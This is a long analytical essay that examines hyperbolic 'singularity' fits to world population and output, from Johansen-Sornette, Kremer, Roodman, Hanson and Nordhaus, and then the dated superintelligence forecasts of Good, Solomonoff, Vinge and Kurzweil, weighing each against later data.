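The 7% may be too small. Johansen and Sornette point out that the population figures for past centuries come from some kind of regression model, because there were no world censuses then. These figures are smoother than real measurements would be, so a curve that fits them closely is partly matching another researcher's curve. Neither the 7% nor the ±5.5 years accounts for this.

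### Johansen and Sornette's change of regime

Johansen and Sornette fitted several curves to the UN population estimates from year 0 to 1998, so their paper is a good guide to the size of model error. They reported that direct fits gave many different solutions, whose typical errors differed by at most a few percent. The fit is degenerate, meaning that quite different constants match the data almost equally well.

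Their first formula added a constant to the 1960 curve. Its best fit put the singularity in 2078, half a century later than the 1960 date, and the exponent at about 1.9, nearly double the 1960 value. The forty extra years of data account for some of the change.

They then added waves to the curve, so that growth speeds up and slows down in cycles, each about 2.8 times shorter than the last as t* approaches. They had seen similar patterns in materials about to break and in stock markets before crashes. The best fit put t* at 2056, and a second solution put it at 2079. The waves reduced the typical error by a factor of about four, but some improvement was guaranteed, because the series is short and the wavy formula has seven adjustable constants where the plain one has four.

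Their headline date, 2052 ± 10, came from repeating the wavy fit after removing the earliest points, removing the latest points or adding one for 1999. Seven of the eight versions agreed reasonably well, but the series that stopped in 1970 did not, so someone using their method that year would have got a clearly different date. The ±10 reflects how much the date depends on individual data points. It doesn't account for the choice of formula, and the plain formula gives 2078, well outside that range.

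The two physicists interpreted the singularity as a sign of a change of regime, and they expected friction to smooth it out. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which whirls faster and faster as it settles. According to the equations it would speed up without limit, but friction stops it. They thought the peak in population growth in 1970, about 80 years before their date for the singularity, showed that the transition had already begun, since 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years of data.

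This accounts for the slowdown, which the 1960 equation could not do. But growth had peaked three decades before they wrote, and they made no prediction for population after 2052 that anyone could check against a count.

They were more specific about the stock market, where the same method gave a singularity in 2053. They expected the Dow Jones index of American shares, then around 11,000, to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. The forecast was fairly close, but steady exponential growth of about 5.5% a year would also have reached 36,000 in 2021, so the Dow's rise isn't evidence that its growth was accelerating.

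### Yakovenko's population peak

Yakovenko had data up to 2023, which clearly show the slowdown, but he divided the record into periods and reached almost the original date. Population grew nearly exponentially from 10,000 to 3,000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then accelerated gently until about 1700. Around 1693 the yearly increase jumped to four times what the earlier curve implied, and from then until 2000 the data follow a hyperbola with its singularity in 2030. If the gentler acceleration had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

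He attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a nearly straight-line relation between population and carbon dioxide in the air from 1700 to 2000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that rise together for three centuries will usually show some such relation. But the break itself is important because it means that the 1960 equation described about three centuries, as Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also concluded, and that extending it over two thousand years was a mistake.

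For the years after 2000, Yakovenko replaced the time left, t* − t, with √((t* − t)² + τ²), where τ is a constant. This makes almost no difference far from t*, but the expression never falls below τ, so the population peaks at K/τ instead of becoming infinite. He fitted τ at 32 years and the peak at 8.23 billion, in 2030. He argues that the cutoff comes from the human life span, because a population cannot change its growth much faster than its members live and die.

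The new formula is symmetrical around 2030, so the population would fall after that year as fast as it rose before it. Yakovenko's curve drops to 5.82 billion by 2062, the same as its value for 1998, which is a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. The data up to 2023 contain no decline, so the predicted fall comes entirely from the choice of formula. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same hyperbola in another way, and in his version the population levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects that version because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak at t*, and the increase had already peaked by about 2000.

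He also uses the new formula to narrow the date, which earlier fits could not do. If the singularity is set at 2040 or 2050, no value of τ makes the formula fit the data after 2000. This is an improvement, but it still depends on the square root being the right way to round off the curve, so his date of 2030 is conditional in the same way as the 1960 equation's 2026.87.

DeGeurin's figure of around 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion, more than three years before the predicted peak. Yakovenko used World Bank numbers, which run slightly below the UN's, so the excess may be small. But the population is still growing by some 70 million people a year. In the UN's medium projection, which is based on birth and death rates by age and country, the population peaks in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that his peak might come a decade or two late and says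 that this would not change his main findings.

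## World output as a runaway curve or as separate eras of growth

World population stopped following the 1960 hyperbola in the 1970s, but world output slowed far less. Since the 1990s the argument for a runaway curve has therefore shifted from population to gross world product, the value of all the goods and services people produce in a year. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its first doublings took thousands of years.

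Some economists see in this record a single process since prehistory, in which a larger economy grows at a faster rate. The curve they fit reaches infinity at a finite date, usually in this century. Others see a few long eras of roughly steady growth, with the growth rate jumping abruptly from one era to the next. The steady growth of recent decades fits the second view but is hard to explain under the first.

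### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that cooperation speeds up growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic argument. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it, and one person's use leaves the idea fully available to others. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

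Kremer combined this with the view of the English economist Thomas Malthus that population grows until it reaches the number that current technology can feed. With land fixed, output is Apᵅ, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. People multiply when output per head is above subsistence and die off when it is below, so population settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If land earns a third of output, 1 − α is one third, and a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people. Technology itself grows at the rate gp, in proportion to the number of possible inventors. Together these steps give

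growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α),

which is hyperbolic growth.

To test the equation, Kremer took 37 periods between one million BC and 1990 and fitted a straight line to the population growth rate in each period against the population at its start. Growth was 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If growth had stayed on that line after 1990, when the population was 5.33 billion, the population would have become infinite in about 2026, the same year as in the 1960 equation.

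Kremer noted the infinity in a footnote and expected falling birth rates to prevent it. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise slowly, and at high incomes people have fewer children. That version is consistent with what has happened since, but in the simple one the fitted line gives growth of 4.3% a year for today's 8.3 billion people, when the actual rate is about 0.8%.

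His other test compares regions instead of using a time series. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest land mass should have progressed fastest, and by 1500 it had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and fire-making and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The four regions still inhabited can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer put the odds of this ranking at 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology.

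Those odds hold only if nothing else ranks the regions in the same order. Larger land masses have more climates and more species that people can domesticate, and these advantages could produce the ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The test still makes Kremer's mechanism more plausible, but a comparison of four regions at one date cannot show that growth accelerates toward a singularity.

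### Roodman's random histories

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, treats world output as a single curve and uses a small example to show why such a system runs away. Output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three creates a second copy of the economy and so doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles what each copy produces. Suppose each input starts at 1 unit and people reinvest output in all four. In the first generation, the inputs rise to 2 and output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation adds 4 units to each input, which brings them to 6 and output to 36. In the third, the inputs reach 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

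The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow built in the 1950s, avoids this because he let technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. Roodman argues that models of this kind produce steady growth only when economists build it in. But a runaway result also depends on assuming that people keep reinvesting output in every input, including more people, and since the 1960s richer societies have had fewer children.

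For the statistical work Roodman reduced the economy to one quantity, output Y, which follows the rule

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + a random shock.

Here s sets the scale, δ is a small allowance for wear and loss, and the exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows the simple hyperbola if B is 1. Any value above 0 sends the curve to infinity in a finite time.

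Ordinary curve fitting adds a separate error to each data point. Roodman put the randomness inside the growth process, using mathematics that financial economists developed to price stock options. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, the new size changes its growth rate, and the effect carries into every later century. He simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of his twenty sample histories, output became infinite before 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

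Roodman's preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, gives a B of 0.55. In simulations starting from 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, in 1990 prices, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of ±16 years. In the fitted model, the chance that output never runs away is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability, like the ±5.5 years in the 1960 paper, leaves out model error. Roodman did not expect infinite output either, and he took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed.

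The date depends on the choice of data, as the four versions in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, show:

| Data begin in | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

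Roodman mildly preferred the last row because technology probably spread differently before people had language, and because yearly figures contain short booms and slumps that bias B downward. But the results differ by up to 32 years, and 2073 lies well outside the 95% range around 2047. The same method applied to population instead of output gives 2175.

Fitting the curve to data that end earlier gives an earlier date. In a side calculation, Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000 and got 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019. With an older output series by the economist Brad DeLong, also ending in 2000, he got 2022, which has already passed.

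Roodman also tested the model out of sample. For each data point, he fitted the model only to earlier years and checked where the actual value fell among the simulated ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the values simulated from the record up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the preceding growth. All four values since 1990 were low in the simulated range. So the Industrial Revolution was too large a jump for one smooth process with random shocks, and recent growth has been too slow and steady for it.

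### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed an account of growth centered on such jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he described world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The number of hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, and the farming economy about every 900 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he put the recent doubling time at about fifteen years and estimated that the transition to industry was still under way, with a final doubling time of about six years.

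One of his versions adds exponentials together. The fastest component starts out too small to notice and eventually outgrows the rest. Taken literally, the formula implies that all the later modes were already present among the earliest humans. A component that doubles every six years and is worth a trillion dollars today would have been worth less than a cent three hundred years ago. The formula is better read as a compact description of the record than as an account of what caused it.

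Average doubling times fit Hanson's account fairly well. In Roodman's series, output doubled about every 200,000 years on average between 1 million BCE and 10,000 BCE, and about every 880 years between 5000 BCE and 1700 CE.

Hanson extended the sequence to a fourth mode. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might shift within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he expected a doubling time of days or weeks within the next century. This estimate assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the past ones. The doubling time fell from 250,000 years to 900, a speed-up of about 280 times, and then from 900 years to six, a speed-up of 150 times. A similar speed-up from six years would give a doubling time of eight to fifteen days. If industry's doubling time is fifteen years instead, its speed-up over farming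 was only 60 times, and repeating that would give a doubling time of three months.

Two ratios are very little to generalise from. If the logarithms of all such ratios come from one bell curve, a standard formula applied to 280 and 150 gives a 95% probability that the next speed-up will fall between 0.23 and about 180,000. A speed-up of 0.23 would mean growth about a quarter as fast as now. The range is this wide because two values, even similar ones like these, can easily come from a distribution with a wide spread.

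The date of the next mode is just as uncertain. It is estimated from how much output grew during each past era. Hanson used a population of 20,000 for two million BC, so if there were about 4 million people when farming began, the population grew 200-fold during the hunting era. Output grew about 250-fold during the farming era, up to 1700. If it grows by the same factor during the industrial era, and growth is 3% a year, that era ends in about 2029 counting from 1700, or about 2050 counting from 1820.

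But Roodman objects that the figure of 20,000 comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population, which is smaller than the total number of people alive. He used an estimate of 125,000 for one million BC. On that figure the hunting era multiplied the population by only 32, and an industrial era with the same growth multiple, counted from 1820, would have ended in 1986. Roodman also found what looks like an arithmetic error in another of Hanson's sources, a 1984 paper that estimates half a million people some time before 500,000 BC, because the land area and density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million.

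### How the early figures were made

Both readings rest on estimates for periods in which nobody counted. The most widely used population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose output estimates most researchers use, drew heavily on the atlas for all years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Roodman notes that published population series seldom differ by more than 30%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database that Roodman used puts the uncertainty at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

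The early output figures are partly derived from theory. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman set income at $400 a head, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. Between the few later dates for which Maddison gave an income, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. In his series, income per head therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, during the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer.

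DeLong instead assumed that income and population growth had always been related as he found them to be from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, and used population growth to estimate incomes as far back as a million years ago. This gave a rise in income from $404 to $494 over the first millennium, while Maddison later estimated a small fall. DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods, but did not do so for earlier centuries. Hanson's modes rest on DeLong's series, so if Hanson kept that adjustment, it accounts for part of the contrast between farming and industry.

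Economists still fill gaps this way. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, reconstructed world output for every year from 2 to 1699 by assuming that the Industrial Revolution required six unlikely steps in succession. A curve fitted to those values would largely reproduce that assumption.

Kremer foresaw some of this criticism and argued that random errors in the population estimates would bias the results against his theory. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth over the following period looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what his theory predicts. He also pointed out that McEvedy and Jones thought in terms of surges after great inventions followed by levelling off, so any bias in their estimates would not favour a smooth acceleration. Both arguments are sound for scattered errors, but they don't help when one early figure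 on which a whole comparison depends is badly wrong.

### Was growth speeding up before industry?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) made the most detailed case against the one-curve reading. The simple hyperbola requires the growth rate to have been roughly proportional to output for most of history before the twentieth century. Garfinkel argued that early data are too poor to show this and that what they do show doesn't support it. When he fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population figures up to 1700 only, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. The data therefore ruled out the simple hyperbola, which needs an exponent of 1, but not exponential growth, which has an exponent of zero. On this view, the close fit over 12,000 years comes mostly from the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel put little weight on his own result, since the data were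 no better for his purpose than for Kremer's.

Roodman's output series shows the same irregularity. Output took about 550 years to double on average in the last millennium BCE, about 1,600 years in the first millennium CE and about 400 years between 1000 and 1700. Growth slowed sharply in the first millennium CE even though the economy was larger than before. The series fits neither a steady farming rate nor an acceleration, and Garfinkel's best guess was that growth varied irregularly under some rough upper limit.

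Kremer had a partial answer. Population grew by an average of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073% a year between the year 1 and 1600, so the rate doubled before industrialization. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that output must have grown more slowly before the year 0 than after it. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 0, and nobody thinks it grew by anything like that much.

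This argument depends on the estimate for the year 0. If output then was much larger than historians think, it may only have doubled by 1500. The same calculation then gives growth of about 100-fold over the ten thousand years before the year 0, which is not far from the usual estimates. The database that Roodman used gives a margin of error of 75% for that date. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data are not good enough to tell whether growth had sped up much in the period leading up to the Industrial Revolution.

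Garfinkel based his preference for eras more on what historians know about how people lived than on the figures. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods at the speed of wind and horses, and did almost no organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of differences weakens the case for a sudden jump, because the changes would have to happen at about the same time. Garfinkel thought they did happen within a few centuries, even if historians cannot fully explain why.

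Roodman replied to Garfinkel that rejecting an exponent of 1 does not settle much, because any value above 0 still leads to a singularity, and his own estimate is 0.55. That is correct, but Garfinkel's range also includes 0. Roodman also observed that Hanson's eras lead to a singularity too. If each era brings eight doublings and runs 100 times faster than the last, the eras converge on a date, as a smooth curve does. After an industrial era with a doubling time of fifteen years, the next era would last about fourteen months, the one after that about four days, and all later eras together little more than an hour.

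### Why linked errors make a fit look too certain

Roodman's other complaint was that people who compare these models rarely say how they measure goodness of fit. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any value. The usual margins of error assume that errors are independent, so that whether one point lies above the curve has no bearing on whether the next one does. But in a series that follows one economy through time, neighbouring errors tend to be alike. A century of disorder lowers several data points in a row, and a curve of the wrong shape misses several in a row in the same direction.

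When errors are linked from one observation to the next, 37 observations may contain no more information than ten or fifteen independent ones. The standard formula treats all 37 as independent, so it gives a margin of error that is too narrow. Trends make the problem worse. In 1974 the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated series that wandered at random and regressed one on the other. The usual test found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the cases, when it should have found one in only one in twenty.

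The standard check is the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are independent and falls toward 0 as they become more alike. Kremer reported 1.10 for his main regression and 0.84 for a version that gives long periods more weight. These values imply correlations between neighbouring errors of about 0.45 and 0.58, so his 37 observations carried roughly as much information as 14 and 10 independent ones. His margins of error should therefore be 1.5 to 2 times as wide. Even then, the slope is at least seven times its margin of error, so the correction does not overturn his result. Kremer also tested for the wandering errors that Granger and Newbold warned about, and his data passed, though only just at the strictest level.

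His result, that growth over a million years was faster when there were more people, therefore holds. But a few eras separated by jumps would also produce a steep upward line, so Garfinkel thought the regression added little to what everyone already knew. The pattern of the errors is more useful for choosing between a smooth curve and separate eras. The data should scatter randomly on both sides of the curve if one smooth process governs growth, but stay on one side for long periods if there are eras. If Roodman's equation were right, errors as closely linked as those in his preferred fit would occur less than 1% of the time. He reported this himself, and conceded in his reply to Garfinkel that growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic.

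### Growth since 1960

The simplest one-curve model, a single hyperbola, was the first to fail. In Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), world output follows one hyperbola from the year 1000 to 1955, with no break at the Industrial Revolution. Nielsen found that output left that curve around 1955 and has since grown almost exponentially. A hyperbola through Roodman's figures for 1000 and 1950 reaches infinity in about 1972.

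Roodman's smaller exponent puts the singularity later, so the model can still be tested. With his constants, it predicts a growth rate for an economy of any size. The table compares the rate predicted from the size of the economy at the start of each period with the actual average over that period, which comes from Roodman's data up to 2019 and from International Monetary Fund growth rates after that.

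| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth in Roodman's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| 2019–2024 | about 2.8% | 7.1% |

Actual growth was far above the equation's rate after the Second World War and has been below it since the 1980s, by a widening margin. The last row is an out-of-sample test. It includes the pandemic, which a model with random shocks allows for, but growth was still only a little over 3% a year from 2022 to 2024. Starting the calculation from 2024 output, with the same constants, moves the median date from 2047 to about 2050.

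The doubling times also contradict the runaway curve. From 1950, world output doubled in about 15 years, then in 18, then in 21. With an exponent of 0.55, each doubling should take about two thirds as long as the one before, so the second and third should have taken about 10 and 7 years. Hanson's reading fits better with the steady growth since the 1970s, which has stayed between about 3% and 4% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that income per head grew by an average of 2.07% a year from 1950 to 2024. But Hanson also estimated that industry was still speeding up toward a six-year doubling time, or growth of about 12% a year, and this has not happened. Industry did not have one steady rate either, since output grew by about 2% a year between 1870 and 1950.

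Some defenders of the one-curve reading explain the slowdown by the break in Kremer's loop. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argued in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the most plausible growth models new ideas take more and more effort to find, so steady growth needs a steadily growing population. These models give no reason to expect faster growth after 1880, but they do produce acceleration when higher output leads to more people, as it did for most of history. This account has the advantage of explaining both periods with one mechanism. It also means that the past curve can't be extended unless something replaces the missing population growth, and economists who expect explosive growth usually propose AI.

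Davidson calculated that Roodman's model gives an even chance of growth above 30% a year by 2043, but he did not base his own case on it. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he argued that growth has risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a similar position and calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to acceleration. Christiano thought history supports "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large change for people who assume the future will resemble the recent past. This is a much weaker claim than a predicted date, and the data since 1960 do not contradict it. However, the last 75 years count for more than their length suggests, because they contain almost four doublings of output, about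 half as many as the whole farming era.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated as a working paper in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus used modern statistics rather than early data. He asked what the economy should look like if computing were about to push growth up without limit, then checked whether it did.

He considered two routes. On the demand side, people might spend a growing share of their money on information goods, whose production grows very fast. If those goods grow by 20% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth is about 2% when they make up 5% of spending and 10.5% when they make up half. On the supply side, the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute computers and other capital for workers. If substitution is hard, output cannot grow much faster than the number and skill of workers allow, however cheap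 computing gets. If it is easy enough, output can keep growing with capital alone. Capital then earns a rising share of income, and since it keeps improving, growth speeds up.

Substitution would show up in the statistics well before growth exploded. Productivity growth should rise, capital should take a larger share of income, and information technology should make up more of the capital stock. Nordhaus found only some of these trends, and they were moving slowly, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

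His method has an advantage over fitting curves to ancient output, because each sign follows from a stated mechanism and can be checked every year. But it can miss a change that comes quickly. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so the tests show only that earlier computers were not replacing workers fast enough to set off runaway growth. Economists would have to repeat the tests with new figures to learn whether the newer systems are replacing workers that fast.

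## Dated predictions of machine superintelligence from Good to Kurzweil

Before Nordhaus tested whether computers were about to set off runaway economic growth, I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had argued that machines would end the old pattern of history by becoming better than people at inventing things. Each gave a cause and a date. Good's deadline passed in 2000. The others' deadlines fall between 2029 and 2045, so their predictions are still open.

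### Good's last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, with each machine designing a better one. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

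Good's argument gives a mechanism but no date. If each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the last, the generations converge on a date, as the doublings of a hyperbola do, but they never converge if each takes equally long. Good did not say which he expected, and Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that he gave no equations. His date was a separate judgment about how soon people could build the first machine. He believed they would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning and memory.

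Nobody had built such a machine by the end of 2000. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. "More probable than not" can mean a probability of 51%, and a forecaster who gives that figure should expect to be wrong about half the time, so one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgment. It is stronger evidence that no machine of 2000 came close. Engineers also took a different route from the one Good expected. They built today's strongest systems by training large networks on huge amounts of text, with no theory of how the brain represents meaning.

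### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the feedback that Good had described into equations. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set at 1. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R for the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists. Then

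dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that a given sum of money buys more artificial scientists as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing improves at a rate proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so the human community alone doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. When the machines equal the human community, c is 2 and the doubling takes two years, and when c is 4 it takes one year.

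Dividing the first equation by the second shows that c² rises in proportion to x. That allows x to drop out, leaving

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest and the equation becomes the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to population. The solution reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff found that this takes about four and a half years if R is 1, meaning that annual spending is enough to duplicate the human community at the starting price. It takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and more than 21 if R is 0.01. Cutting the spending a hundredfold delays what he called the "infinity point" by only about 17 years.

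To find the starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the creative part of the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion that year. If the price halved every four years, they would cost $100 million in about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and gives a date of about 2036 for infinity.

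The date also depended on the software being ready, which made it much less certain. Solomonoff thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. Self-improving programs and machines that could read English would follow within five or ten years, and a machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields a few years later. His intervals add up to a date between about 2020 and the 2070s for the final stage, a machine community many times as capable as the human one.

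Solomonoff said that an equation usually stops being valid where it gives an infinity. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the last 11 years, enough to produce a century's worth of science in one year. He also admitted that the steady fall in computing costs had depended on radically new technologies, and that he had only faith in past performance as a reason to expect more of them.

Solomonoff's figures for hardware contain two large errors that mostly cancel. In 1985, $10 million bought a Cray supercomputer that did about a billion calculations a second. By 2025 a $2,000 graphics card did about 100 trillion, so computing per dollar had improved several hundred million times, not the thousand times he had expected. But he also seems to have underestimated the brain, whose capacity Kurzweil later put at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, about ten million times what Solomonoff's price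 implied. On Kurzweil's figure, brain-equivalent hardware cost about $200,000 in 2025, only 20 times what Solomonoff had predicted.

The equations give worse predictions when they use actual spending. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At the machine price Solomonoff expected for 2025, $300 billion a year makes R equal to 3,000, and the equation then reaches infinity about five weeks after the start. The result is absurd because the model assumes that money turns into scientists at once and that their ideas turn into cheaper computers at once, with no time for building factories or running experiments.

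Solomonoff's prediction about language was more accurate. He argued that a machine would have to learn English as a child does, because programming every shade of meaning would be too much work. Programs did learn to read almost any English text, but they learned from enormous quantities of writing and without the general theory he had expected to come first.

### Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030

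Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward (Vinge, 1993). He described four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might gain superhuman ability through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depended largely on hardware, and he based his date mostly on its steady improvement over previous decades.

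Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such results within thirty years. To avoid a date that could keep moving, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge argued that after the event, more intelligent minds would make still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and that developments people had expected to take a million years might come within a century. He believed the singularity required superhuman minds, and that without them there would only be a glut of technology that people never properly absorbed.

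He reported that experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The majority expected parity in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. The largest machines of the time did about 10¹¹ calculations a second, so these estimates imply that the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10²¹. Supercomputers passed the lower figure around 2005. The largest AI clusters can now do more than 10²⁰ low-precision calculations a second, which is close to the higher figure.

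Vinge thought the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware has come first, as he expected, if the lower and middle estimates of the computing power needed are right, since computers have met those estimates for years.

He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would live in a golden age that was also an end of progress. Part of this came true. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total performance kept growing.

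If he was right, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the takeover has begun, but there is little sign of technological unemployment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

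### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 to time his own products. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. According to his law, the price and capacity of what he calls information technologies, such as computing and communication, follow predictable exponential curves because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next.

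Kurzweil's main evidence is the amount of computing a dollar buys. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) traces this amount from the machines that processed the 1890 US census through two world wars and the Great Depression, and finds a smooth curve. He calls the growth "doubly exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He also supported the law with a chart of milestones going back to the beginning of life.

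In Kurzweil's account, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is only the latest stage of this curve. Each kind of technology follows an S-curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the pressure to find a replacement led to transistors, and integrated circuits followed in the 1960s. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He argues that growth in computing can continue for a long time because representing a bit takes almost no material or energy, and he expects computing to reach its physical limits late in this century. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that every exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve, including the long-run curve Kurzweil describes.

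Research pressure explains why engineers look for a replacement, but it does not ensure that they find one in time to keep the curve smooth. The law's scope is also hard to define. When critics noted that the number of blades on a razor does not grow exponentially, Kurzweil answered that razors are not yet an information technology. That is reasonable for razors, but the same answer allows a defender of the law to exclude any technology that falls behind. Kurzweil did commit to a prediction about medicine, saying in 2010 that it had just become an information technology and would switch from linear to exponential progress. Life expectancy in the United States has barely changed since then.

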